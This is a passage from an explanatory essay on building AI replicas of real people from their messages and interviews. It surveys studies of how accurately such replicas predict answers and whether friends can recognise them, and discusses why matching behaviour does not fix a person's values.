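Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team, a 29-year-old man, using prompts of about 31,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a whole word). They report that about 1,500 of these tokens were instructions, including a ban on bullet points and other habits of AI assistants. Another 400 gave his scores on a personality test, 600 described his writing style, and 3,300 were an autobiography he wrote in an hour. The remaining 25,000 or so were his old messages.

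His archive of 434,085 messages from six platforms was far too long for a prompt, so the system used retrieval. Software cut the archive into chunks of 500 tokens and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Whenever a new message arrived, the software turned the current conversation into a vector and added the 50 chunks with the closest vectors to the prompt.

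Ordinary retrieval finds passages that resemble the conversation, which aren't always the ones that help. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found in *IMPersona* that it often brought back disconnected or outdated memories. They had a language model summarise each conversation as a memory, group related memories into larger ones, and group those into general themes, such as several years of quiz competitions. The system then started from the themes and looked up details only when needed.

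To fine-tune a model, builders turn the archive into pairs, each with a conversation up to some point and the reply that the person actually sent. They adjust the model's weights to make that reply more probable. Adjusting all the weights can damage the model's general abilities, so many builders use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves a matrix of weights W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

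W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B is 4,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 4,000, so the builders train only 32,000 numbers.

Retrieval and fine-tuning preserve somewhat different aspects of a person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared them using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. When asked what films it liked, the fine-tuned model replied briefly in the volunteer's style but named only genres. The model with retrieval mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like him. When people who knew the volunteer ranked the replies, fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, retrieval helped more with opinions, and combining the two worked best.

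Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, found a similar division using published interviews. They fine-tuned a small model separately on each of 100 public figures and compared it with the same model given 100 interview answers in its prompt. The fine-tuned models matched the person's personality better (77.8% against 74.8%), but more of their answers contradicted known facts (16.6% against 13.8%). Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how someone communicates but not what they know. However, the fine-tuned models also did better on multiple-choice questions about the person (79.0% against 75.4%), so they seem to have absorbed facts that they failed to use in free conversation.

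Adding older material doesn't always help. In the study by Guo and colleagues, replies grew closer to the volunteer's own wording as the system drew on up to about eight years of messages, but with more years the scores levelled off and then fell slightly. The volunteer may have changed since writing the oldest messages, as Coles's views on cryonics did.

### Identifying a person and reconstructing one

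It takes about 33 bits of information to single out one person among eight billion, since 33 yes-or-no answers have 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible combinations. This assumes the questions are independent and split people evenly. In practice, ordinary facts such as a date of birth, a postcode and a job are often enough. A replica could therefore contain enough information to identify its original beyond doubt and still lack almost everything the original knew.

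Some rough figures for what the usual materials contain help to show the difference. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, worked from the Facebook posts of 125 people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recorded two-hour interviews, with transcripts averaging 6,491 words. Li and colleagues collected an average of 671 interview answers for each of 1,000 public figures. The man whom Wellyanto and colleagues imitated had sent about 169,000 of the messages in his archive, and the table assumes seven words for each, the average in their game. It also assumes that each word carries about 6 bits. (Shieber's 5 bits would lower every figure by a sixth.)

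| Material | Words | Bits, very roughly | Share of estimated human memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to single out one person | – | 33 | – |
| One user's Facebook posts | 867 | 5,000 | 0.0003% |
| Two-hour interview | 6,491 | 40,000 | 0.003% |
| A public figure's interviews | 57,000 | 340,000 | 0.02% |
| One man's messages, 2013–2024 | 1.2 million | 7 million | 0.5% |
| Human memory | – | 1.5 billion | 100% |

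The last figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated in 1986 how much people remember, using experiments on how fast they take in and forget material. At 40,000 bits per interview, recording that much would take 37,500 interviews, or more than eight years of talking day and night, even if the person never repeated themselves.

These figures are only a guide to scale, because many of the bits in a transcript reflect which of several equivalent phrases the speaker happened to use, rather than useful knowledge about them. Multiple-choice answers contain much less information but can be just as useful. A choice among five options carries at most 2.3 bits, so a couple of hundred answers carry perhaps 500. When Park and colleagues predicted people's answers to a social survey, a model given each person's other survey answers did as well as one given the whole interview, because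 those answers bore on the questions being predicted.

The 1.5 billion bits also include much that Coles had in common with other people, such as English words, the layout of a kitchen and what happens at a funeral. A language model already has most of that. Nobody knows how large the common part is, but even if it were 99%, the remaining 15 million bits would be about twice the content of the ten-year message archive.

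A model can also use general knowledge to infer facts about a person that the data don't include. Park and colleagues describe a participant who said in the interview that they were enrolled in school. From this, the model could answer a survey question about having a supervisor at work, since a full-time student probably had none. They estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model had little information beyond how similar people tend to answer.

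This kind of inference works only to the extent that a fact depends on something in the data. From Coles's career, a model can infer that he knew how to read a death certificate, but not the name of a childhood pet. It can at best guess the most common name, and if 3% of pets at the time had that name, it will be wrong 97% of the time, even if it imitates his voice perfectly. Li and colleagues found that answers about definite facts, such as a person's roles and background, contradicted the record most often, roughly 16% to 23% of the time. Answers about motivations and values did so less than 3.5% of the time, although it is also easier to answer those questions too vaguely to be contradicted.

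General knowledge therefore fills the gaps with what Coles shared with people like him. A replica with little data will tend to be a typical retired scientist with his name and a few of his stories.

### Predicting a thousand people's answers

Park and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether personal data can overcome this tendency. The study first appeared in 2024, and the current version, from 2026, adds new methods and a much newer model. They recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, race, region, education and political party. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, starting from set questions, including one about their life story, and choosing follow-ups as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), which covers subjects such as religion, family and politics, took a personality test, and played five economic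 games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The model Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same questions as each participant five times, with different information each time: demographic facts, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. Park and colleagues withheld the answer to whichever question the model was predicting. They also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

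The model matched 60.4% of participants' survey answers when given only demographic facts, 69.4% when given the interview, and 72.8% when given both the interview and survey answers. Participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

The obvious way to score a replica is to divide its accuracy by the retest figure. This gives 72.8 / 79.5 = 92% for the best of the five. But the baseline here, from always giving the sample's most common answer, is 59.3%, which comes to 75% on the same scale. A fairer score starts from that baseline. If a is the replica's accuracy, b the baseline and r the retest agreement, the share of the available gap that the replica closes is

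(a − b) / (r − b)

For the best replica this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%.

| How the answers were produced | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
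| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The correction matters most for the demographic replica. A company could truthfully advertise it as 76% as accurate as the customer's own repeated answers, although it closes only 5% of the gap. The 2024 version of the study became known for an 85% figure, which came from the same kind of division and described interview-based replicas that used an older model. The equivalent figure for interview-based replicas is now 87%, but they close only half the gap.

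Even the corrected score doesn't measure what percentage of a person a replica captures. The baseline depends on what the guesser knows, and 59.3% assumes knowledge of how the other participants answered. Guessing the most common answers in the public 2022 survey was right 56.3% of the time, on a slightly smaller set of questions. The retest figure isn't a strict upper limit either, because a replica can exceed it by leaving out a person's indecision. Suppose a woman would answer yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest. Her answers on two different days would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a replica that always said yes would match her 80% of the time.

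The fine-tuned model in the table was a smaller one, Qwen3.5-27B. Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test, then tested it on people whose answers were not in the training data. It scored 69.0% before this training, which added about six points, all from learning how people in general answer these questions. But a version with only demographic facts reached 62.2%. Accurate prediction required both learning how people's answers are related and having detailed information about the individual.

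When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, the replicas' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with bullet points that removed the participant's own wording, accuracy was 68.7%. So these scores depend very little on how participants talk, which is most of what a friend would notice in conversation. Much longer interviews of the same kind also seem unlikely to close the remaining gap.

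The personality test gave a similar result. On a five-point scale, the typical error was 0.47 for replicas built from interview and survey data, 0.65 for giving everyone the average score, and 0.30 for the participants' own retest, so these replicas closed about half the gap between the average score and the retest. Richer data brought no improvement in the economic games, the tasks in which participants could gain or lose money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.29 with the richer data, 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.28 for predicting the average choice, and 0.21 for the participants' own retest.

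Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterward. The results for the economic games, at least, are not what the company would want.

### The Columbia studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based at Columbia University, came to a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 measured outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. A language model given each person's earlier answers then took the same studies.

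They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the error is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 0.833. This measure is generous, since random answers scored 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with no personal information, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 with the full set of more than 500 answers. The full set added 0.014 to the score with no personal information.

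Converting that to the corrected scale requires knowing how consistent people are on these outcomes. An earlier study of the same panel reported an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of the participants' own consistency, which implies a consistency of about 82%. If consistency were the same for the new outcomes, the replicas would have closed (0.748 − 0.734) / (0.82 − 0.734), or about 16%, of the gap.

Peng and colleagues also measured, for each outcome, the correlation between replicas and people, which shows whether people who scored higher had replicas that scored higher. The correlation averaged 0.20 for replicas built from fuller personal data, 0.15 for those built from demographic facts, and 0.08 for those given no personal information. Personal data improved correlation more than it improved accuracy. To explain how this can happen, they give the example of two people who rate their lack of control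 over their lives at 2 and 4. Replicas built from demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while fuller replicas might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are wrong by one point, but only the fuller replicas put the two people in the right order.

They then identified five ways the replicas distorted people's answers. In their 2026 version, Park and colleagues checked replicas built from interviews and surveys for most of these distortions and got better results.

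| Distortion | Columbia studies | Park and colleagues' later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Replicas were closer to the model's generic answers than to the person's | Reversed: they matched generic answers 64% of the time and the person 73% |
| Stereotyping | Replicas were closer to answers based on demographic facts than to the person's | Reversed, by 3.6 percentage points |
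| Uneven accuracy | Replicas were better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views | Gaps by education and income were no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | Replicas were more trusting of people and friendlier to technology | Almost no partisan lean, though this is a narrower test |
| Excessive rationality | Replicas knew more and reasoned better than the people | No improvement |

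The first distortion also affects the spread of answers. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the replicas varied less than the people did. Peng and colleagues compare a language model to a prior belief about how anyone would answer, and personal data should shift that belief towards the individual. The data moved their replicas in roughly the right direction, but not far enough.

The last distortion appears in other data too. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on classic experiments about errors of judgement, which a faithful replica should make as often as the original does. In one, people first see an arbitrary number and then estimate how many countries there are in Africa, and the number usually pulls their estimates towards it. Replicas based on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. Another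 experiment offers a vaccine that carries some risk. About 45% of people typically refuse it, but the replicas refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. The models each reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects that appeared in the human sample.

### Why the results differ

A corrected score of 67% in one study and something like 16% in another can't both describe how good replicas are in general. One reason the scores differ is how closely the data relates to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a social survey from an interview about people's lives and from their other answers to the same survey. They removed duplicate questions, but many related ones remained. Peng and colleagues used mostly psychological tests to predict reactions to new situations. Relevance also mattered when Zhang and Ma varied the input for a personality test. The answers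 most relevant to the traits did nearly as well as the full set, and demographic facts did much worse.

The data in the Columbia studies may have contained little of what was needed. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same data, along with up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The language model had seen none of those answers but did about as well as the conventional model did with 180 of them. Its general knowledge of people therefore helped, but no method came close to predicting individuals well from that data.

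The choice of language model explains part of the difference, though probably not most of it. The Columbia results came from GPT-4.1, which is older than the model Park and colleagues used. But Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got with any setup was 0.23. Running the newest models on the Columbia questions, alongside interviews with the same people, would separate the effects of the model, the data and the questions, but nobody has yet published such a test.

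Some of the studies only seem to disagree, because they use "correlation" for two different calculations. The 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their replica's across many questions. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that they love their family and strongly disagrees that they enjoy queuing. A replica that always gives those two answers will correlate perfectly with nearly everyone, even though it can't tell people apart. Peng and colleagues instead calculated the correlation across people on a given question, which would reveal this failure. Zhang and Ma made both calculations on the same data. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random answers might produce.

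Low error can mislead in the same way. Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three smaller models to read a person's Facebook posts and then complete a personality questionnaire as that person. For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, better than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. But two of the smaller models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. Most of the users were very open to experience, so a model that assumed this about everyone would have a low error.

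GPT-4's error varied with users' true openness scores. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter, where GPT-4 did worse than the random draws. These were old models that typically had fewer than 900 words to work from, so the figures are weak evidence of what is possible now. It is still worth dividing users this way, because someone who wants a replica of themselves needs to know how well the system does for people as unusual as they are.

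### Whether people who know the original can tell

Recognition tests use human judges instead of a questionnaire, and the results depend heavily on who the judges are. In the early test with Daniel Dennett, Schwitzgebel and colleagues showed people his answer to each question alongside four from the fine-tuned GPT-3 and asked them to pick his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of GPT-3's answers more often than Dennett's. Participants with no special knowledge of philosophy did little better than chance.

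Guo and colleagues found the same division with a private individual. They wrote 60 questions, half everyday conversation and half about opinions, and asked judges to rank the volunteer's real reply among five machine-made ones. Seven friends who had known him for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any other. Five strangers preferred some of the machine-made replies to his. They had read only a short profile of him, so they could judge only whether a reply sounded plausible for someone with that background.

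In the largest of these tests, Shi and colleagues made replicas of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them. Each participant chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a replica, then decided which it was. The best replica was mistaken for the real person in 44.4% of chats. It used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the person's messages and connected to the layered memory described earlier. The best replica that relied on prompting used a much more capable Claude model and was mistaken for the person in 25.0% of chats, compared with 5.4% for one built with GPT-4o. Participants often identified the prompted replicas because they were too polished or too enthusiastic.

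Judges who expect a trick will also suspect the real person, so the 44.4% should be compared with how often they recognised the real person, which was in only 70.5% of chats. They spotted the best replica in 55.6%. If half of a judge's conversations were with the person and half with that replica, the judge would be right (70.5 + 55.6) / 2 = 63% of the time. That is better than chance, but by less than one might expect of friends and relatives. The training cost less than $5 in computing, and a version trained on only 500 examples of the person's messages did as well as the best prompted model. The models were modest by 2026 standards, so newer ones might well do better.

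Wellyanto and colleagues let the judge talk to both players at once. When their system played against the man it imitated, 13 of 20 friends and colleagues picked the real man. When it played against a friend of his who was also pretending to be him, the judges took the system for him in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but there were so few rounds that the 13 out of 20 is compatible with judges picking him out anywhere from about 43% to 82% of the time.

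Their first experiment, which involved no AI, may be more informative. Ten groups of three friends played the same game among themselves, and the judge picked the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. If friends can often pass for one another, a machine that passes has shown little more than that it can imitate the same habits.

Interviews after the games support that reading. The players said they had relied mainly on vocabulary, typing habits, and signs of how outgoing or conscientious someone was. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, so an impersonator whose values and preferences were very different from the original person's could still have won.

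## Why matching behaviour does not fix a person's values

Suppose a woman gives 10% of her income to a poverty charity every year for ten years, and the charity prints her name in its annual report. Two companies each build a replica of her from her letters and bank records. One replica has learned to care about the poor, and the other about her reputation. Both correctly predict all ten gifts. If the charity then stops publishing names, the first replica keeps giving but the second stops.

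Both replicas would almost certainly have made each gift, so the record of ten gifts gives no reason to prefer either one, and a hundred such gifts would not help. A single secret gift would be more informative. If care for the poor makes such a gift 95% likely and care for reputation makes it 10% likely, someone who began with even odds should become about 90% sure (0.95 / 1.05) that she cares about the poor. Useful evidence comes from situations in which the possible motives lead to different choices, and a record of ordinary life may contain very few of them.

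Even that kind of evidence can have more than one explanation. Suppose the real woman stops giving once her name no longer appears. She may have only wanted the credit, or she may care about the poor but be forgetful, and have relied on the published list to remind her of her promise. An executor who believed the first explanation would end the gifts, while one who believed the second would set up a standing order.

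### Separating what someone wants from how they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this difficulty remains even when an observer knows everything a person would do. They describe a person in two parts. A *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a *policy*, π, which lists what the person does in each situation:

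p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. The vain donor and the forgetful donor have different reward functions and planners, but the same policy.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. So the woman's behaviour does not rule out any reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly:

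1. She wants nothing. Every action scores 0, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
2. She wants exactly what she does. Whatever she does scores 1, everything else scores 0, and her planner picks the highest score.
3. She always does what she least wants. Whatever she does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and her planner picks the lowest score.

They also show that the true explanation has a mirror image, made by reversing both the reward function and the planner. If the woman cares about the poor and sometimes forgets to give, in the mirror image she wants them to suffer and keeps helping them by mistake.

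These explanations are absurd, and the natural response is to prefer a simpler one. To test that response, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can work out the policy from any explanation that fits, by running the planner on the reward function. Another short program can build each degenerate explanation from the policy. Putting the two together gives

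K(degenerate) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(true) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The degenerate explanations are therefore never much more complex than the true one. The mirror image needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as complex as the true one too.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is probably a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must include each of the person's biases. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Their proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since in a contrived language any explanation can be the shortest.

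Whether this matters depends on what the copy is for. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same result, compares this to physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data can separate them, and a physicist can use either. Similarly, a copy that reproduced the woman's whole policy would give when she would give, and nobody would need to know why. The reasons matter once somebody wants the copy to do what she would have *wanted*, for instance by managing her money without her forgetfulness. An agent that tried this with no assumptions about her planner would risk a large loss. Whatever it did, some reward function consistent with all her behaviour would put its loss at half the maximum or more.

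### Assumptions, answers and brains

People constantly infer one another's motives, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is sensible, which they did not get from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people seldom achieve the opposite of what they want year after year, which is enough to dismiss the degenerate explanations and the mirror image.

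Behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish the vain donor from the forgetful one, and people bring different assumptions to such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a decision puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's values therefore also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Two careful readers of Coles's letters could reach different views of what he cared about without either having misread them.

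Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers reward functions from behaviour, usually state their assumptions as equations. One common assumption is that a person takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q is the long-run value of the action to that person, and a higher β means that they choose the better action more reliably. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under this assumption and two other standard ones. The ambiguity is harmless when the inferred reward function is used in the environment where it was learned, but may not be in a new one. For example, the two replicas of the donor were interchangeable until the charity changed its policy.

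Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a very wrong reward function. The results are highly sensitive, for example, to the *discount factor*, which measures how much a benefit counts if it comes later. Suppose the charity offers to add 8% to the woman's gift if she waits a year, and she gives at once. A modeller who assumes that she counts next year's benefits at 95% of this year's calculates that waiting was worth 1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026 times as much as giving at once, so she seems to have wanted something other than to help the poor, perhaps to be thanked sooner. If she really counts next year's benefits at 90%, waiting was worth only 0.972 times as much, and her choice fits someone who cared about the poor but was slightly impatient.

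Another reply is that we could ask her what she values. Her answers help a good deal if she is honest and knows herself well, but those are assumptions about her planner. The vain donor would also say that she cares about the poor, since saying so helps her reputation. People's answers about their own values can even depend on the order of the questions.

Evidence from the brain could distinguish two people who behave identically. If the woman's gifts depended on circuits that respond to being watched, that would count as evidence of vanity. But researchers would first have to establish which brain activity amounts to wanting something, and which to habit or fear. The information may well be somewhere in her brain, since she knows what she wants, but a complete description of her neurons would not by itself show which activity is the wanting. Researchers would have to classify some of the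 activity using information from elsewhere, though they would probably need less of it than they would with behaviour alone.

### Equal scores on the test, different choices afterwards

Most builders of replicas adjust a model until it predicts a person's answers, then test it on answers they held back, without ever writing down a reward function. The same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently when conditions change, a weakness that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named *underspecification* in 2020.

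Two replicas can match a person equally well on a test and still differ from each other. If each matches the person on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and they never make the same mistake, they disagree with each other on 40% of the questions. They could disagree on every question of a kind that the test left out.

Peng and colleagues report that, on the Columbia studies' question about lack of control, replicas built from demographic facts were nearly as accurate as those built from fuller data (0.892 versus 0.907), but their answers correlated much less with people's answers (0.105 versus 0.555).

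People tend to stay with an option already selected for them. In the same studies, the replicas showed this default effect strongly in a well-known published experiment, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the language model's training text probably included the published experiment. A tester who used only classic experiments would have concluded that the replicas shared this human tendency.

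Moral judgements can match while the reasons behind them differ. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five language models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. Both models and people judged a physician who learns that a colleague is billing for treatment he never gave, and who either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models mostly ranked the physician's character as people did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in the smaller group, although these are based on only four averages.

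People and the models explained his conduct differently. In the smaller group, people thought a physician who reported the fraud wanted to help others no more than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale), while the models rated the reporting physician's wish to help 0.65 to 3.52 points higher. On average, the models also rated his wish to harm the colleague about one point lower than people did.

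These models answered for simulated members of the public, not for particular people, so the result is only indirect evidence of how a replica might go wrong. People who saw hostility in the physician tended to think somewhat less of his character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. A replica with the same weaker link could agree with its original about every well-meaning whistleblower but approve of a spiteful one whom the original would have condemned.

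### Where the personal data are silent

When a replica built on a language model has to answer a question that its data don't cover, its answer depends on what the underlying model tends to produce. Wu and Shi (2026) show this in a follow-up experiment in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They used a similar story about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues have misled customers, and had the model Gemma 4 12B complete a sentence about why he acted as he did, 100 times for each version of the story. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people had mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, but the model did so in 0% to 1% of its completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, the model mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of completions.

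The model could attribute malice, but it almost never did so unless the text supplied a reason. If a replica behaves the same way, it will show the original person's suspicions and resentments only where the archive explicitly records them.

Wu and Shi also looked inside the model to see where the charity came from. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the stated motive. They used these texts to train *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a motive. They put the probes' readings and the model's own ratings on one scale, where 1 matched texts that stated the motive and 0 matched texts that stated its opposite.

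When the physician reported the fraud, whether inside the clinic or to the authorities, the model's internal readings and its ratings did not differ reliably for self-interest or the wish to harm. The model does not seem to have represented his motives as darker than it rated them. For the kinder motives, its ratings were much higher than the internal readings. When he reported the fraud inside the clinic, duty had an internal reading of 0.69 and a rating of 1.18, while concern for others had 0.05 and 0.79. A probe can miss what it was not trained to find, but the internal reading did rise to about 1 when the story stated outright that he wanted to harm his colleague. Internal evidence answered a question here that ratings could not, and it depended on texts that people had labelled in advance.

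Correcting the bias may be difficult. When Wu and Shi shifted the model's internal activity towards a malevolent motive, its ratings of both malevolent motives reached the human level, but its rating of duty hardly moved until the shift was so large that its ratings of the other motives had overshot that level.

Newer and larger models have the same tendency. Wu and Shi tested four Claude models, including Opus 5.5. All four gave a physician who reported the fraud higher ratings for wanting to help others than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points.

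Replicas of real individuals also tend toward the underlying model's own answers. In the Columbia studies, on a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they copied, but by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal data. Their answers correlated less with people's on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than another. They also expressed more willingness than their originals to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Park and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that enough relevant data can outweigh the model's own tendencies, but nobody has such data for every decision a person might face.

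An experiment on moral choices suggests that even relevant data may not be enough if the model uses them poorly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used data from 132 people, each of whom had made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The researchers gave eight language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. They also fitted two simple conventional models to the 20 choices they had given the language models.

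| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language models shown none of the person's choices | 54–64% (average 58.6%) |
| Language models shown 20 choices | 51–64% (average 58.4%) |
| Decision tree fitted to the 20 choices | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the 20 choices | 82.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The 20 choices clearly contained useful information about the person's values, but on average they did not make the language models more accurate. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had the choices only in their prompts, so newer models or individual fine-tuning might do better. The conventional models could answer only questions about kidneys. A builder who wanted a copy to apply someone's values to a new kind of problem would still need something like a language model, along with its tendencies.

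How steady a replica's moral opinions are may depend largely on which company's model the builder picks. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a questionnaire about moral concerns while playing various characters. How consistently a model answered as the same character varied more than tenfold between models, and model family explained almost all of that variation. How much a model's answers changed from one character to another varied far less, by a factor of 1.6.

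One possible remedy is to avoid *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw predictor of text into a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes research using the Psych-201 benchmark in which post-training made models from several families behave less like people. Giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. A replica built on a raw model might well behave more like a human, and less politely, but it would still have to fill the gaps, presumably with whatever was common in its training text.

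The donor's records don't show what she would do in secret, and a model that tends to attribute people's actions to duty and generosity will probably predict that she would keep giving anonymously, whatever her real motive. If she was vain, the replica will be a better person than she was. Her family might not mind, but the error could matter to a charity that consulted replicas of 100,000 donors before it stopped publishing names. If the replicas all used the same model, they would tend to err in the same direction, and the charity could lose far more money than it expected.

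### Copying the mechanism

An emulation seems to avoid these problems. Its builders don't have to decide whether the woman cares about the poor or her reputation. If the emulation reproduces the processes in her brain that led her to give, it should respond to secrecy as she would have. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is no obstacle, because copying the brain copies the planner and the reward function together, so nobody has to separate them. An emulation also has no language model to fill the gaps with its own tendencies. This is probably the best reason to prefer an emulation to a replica when values matter most.

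It holds only if the builders measured the mechanism. If they left many properties of her cells unmeasured and adjusted them until the emulation's activity or conversation looked right, the donor's problem arises again in the emulated brain. Like the lobster circuits that shared a rhythm, many settings of the emulation might fit the woman's record but produce different behaviour once giving became secret. Builders who took the missing values from other people's brains, as Coles's builders would have to, would be filling gaps with what is typical of people, much as a language model does.

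The mechanism also has to keep changing. Coles rejected cryonics before he chose it, so an emulation of his younger brain that couldn't learn would have kept rejecting it. The body and surroundings matter too, since people choose differently when they are hungry, lonely or in pain.

Small errors in motivation have their greatest effect on close decisions. Suppose that giving is worth 10.2 to the woman and keeping the money is worth 10.0, on some arbitrary scale, and that she chooses according to the equation above with β = 10. In any year she gives with probability

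1 / (1 + e^(−10 × 0.2)) ≈ 88%

If the emulation values giving 3% less than she did, giving is worth about 9.9 to it, and the probability falls to about 26%. The same error would not change whether it rescued a drowning child if rescue was worth 20 and walking past 10. But many of the decisions people would want a faithful copy to make, such as how to divide an estate or when to stop treatment, are hard because the considerations are nearly balanced. An error in mood or in a neuromodulator that affected the whole brain could tip many such decisions the same way.

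If slight errors often turned people into someone else, friends would notice quickly, and the builders could throw out the faulty model. That should catch the drastic cases. A donor who stops giving after being uploaded is harder to judge, because real people also stop giving, and her goals might have changed for ordinary reasons. Testers could easily mistake a fault for a change of heart.

An emulation would at least allow a test that nobody can run on a living person. Testers could start it twice from the same saved state and tell it in one run that the charity will publish its name, and in the other that the gift will stay secret. If it gave only in the first run, they would know that publicity mattered, but not whether the emulation was vain or forgetful. A faithful copy of a forgetful woman ought to be forgetful too. But if she had always wished she were not, an executor who followed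 the copy's behaviour would preserve her lapses instead of doing what she wanted.

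## Specifying and checking fidelity when an AI builds the copy

People may be unable to trace a brain's neurons and work out the missing parameters unaided, so they might ask a capable AI to make the copy. A human colleague told to "make a faithful copy of Coles" would know roughly what Coles's friends cared about, and today's language models would probably understand the request about as well. But people would still need a standard for training the AI and checking its work. If that standard is slightly wrong, a capable AI may meet it with a copy that Coles's friends would reject.

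### Adequate and faithful

Yudkowsky poses this problem for an AI that carries out tasks people give it. They ask it to scan somebody's brain and run a simulation faster than the brain itself could run. He calls the simulation *adequate* if using it gives nearly the same expected value as using the original, whatever people wanted the original for:

|V(original) − V(simulation)| < ε

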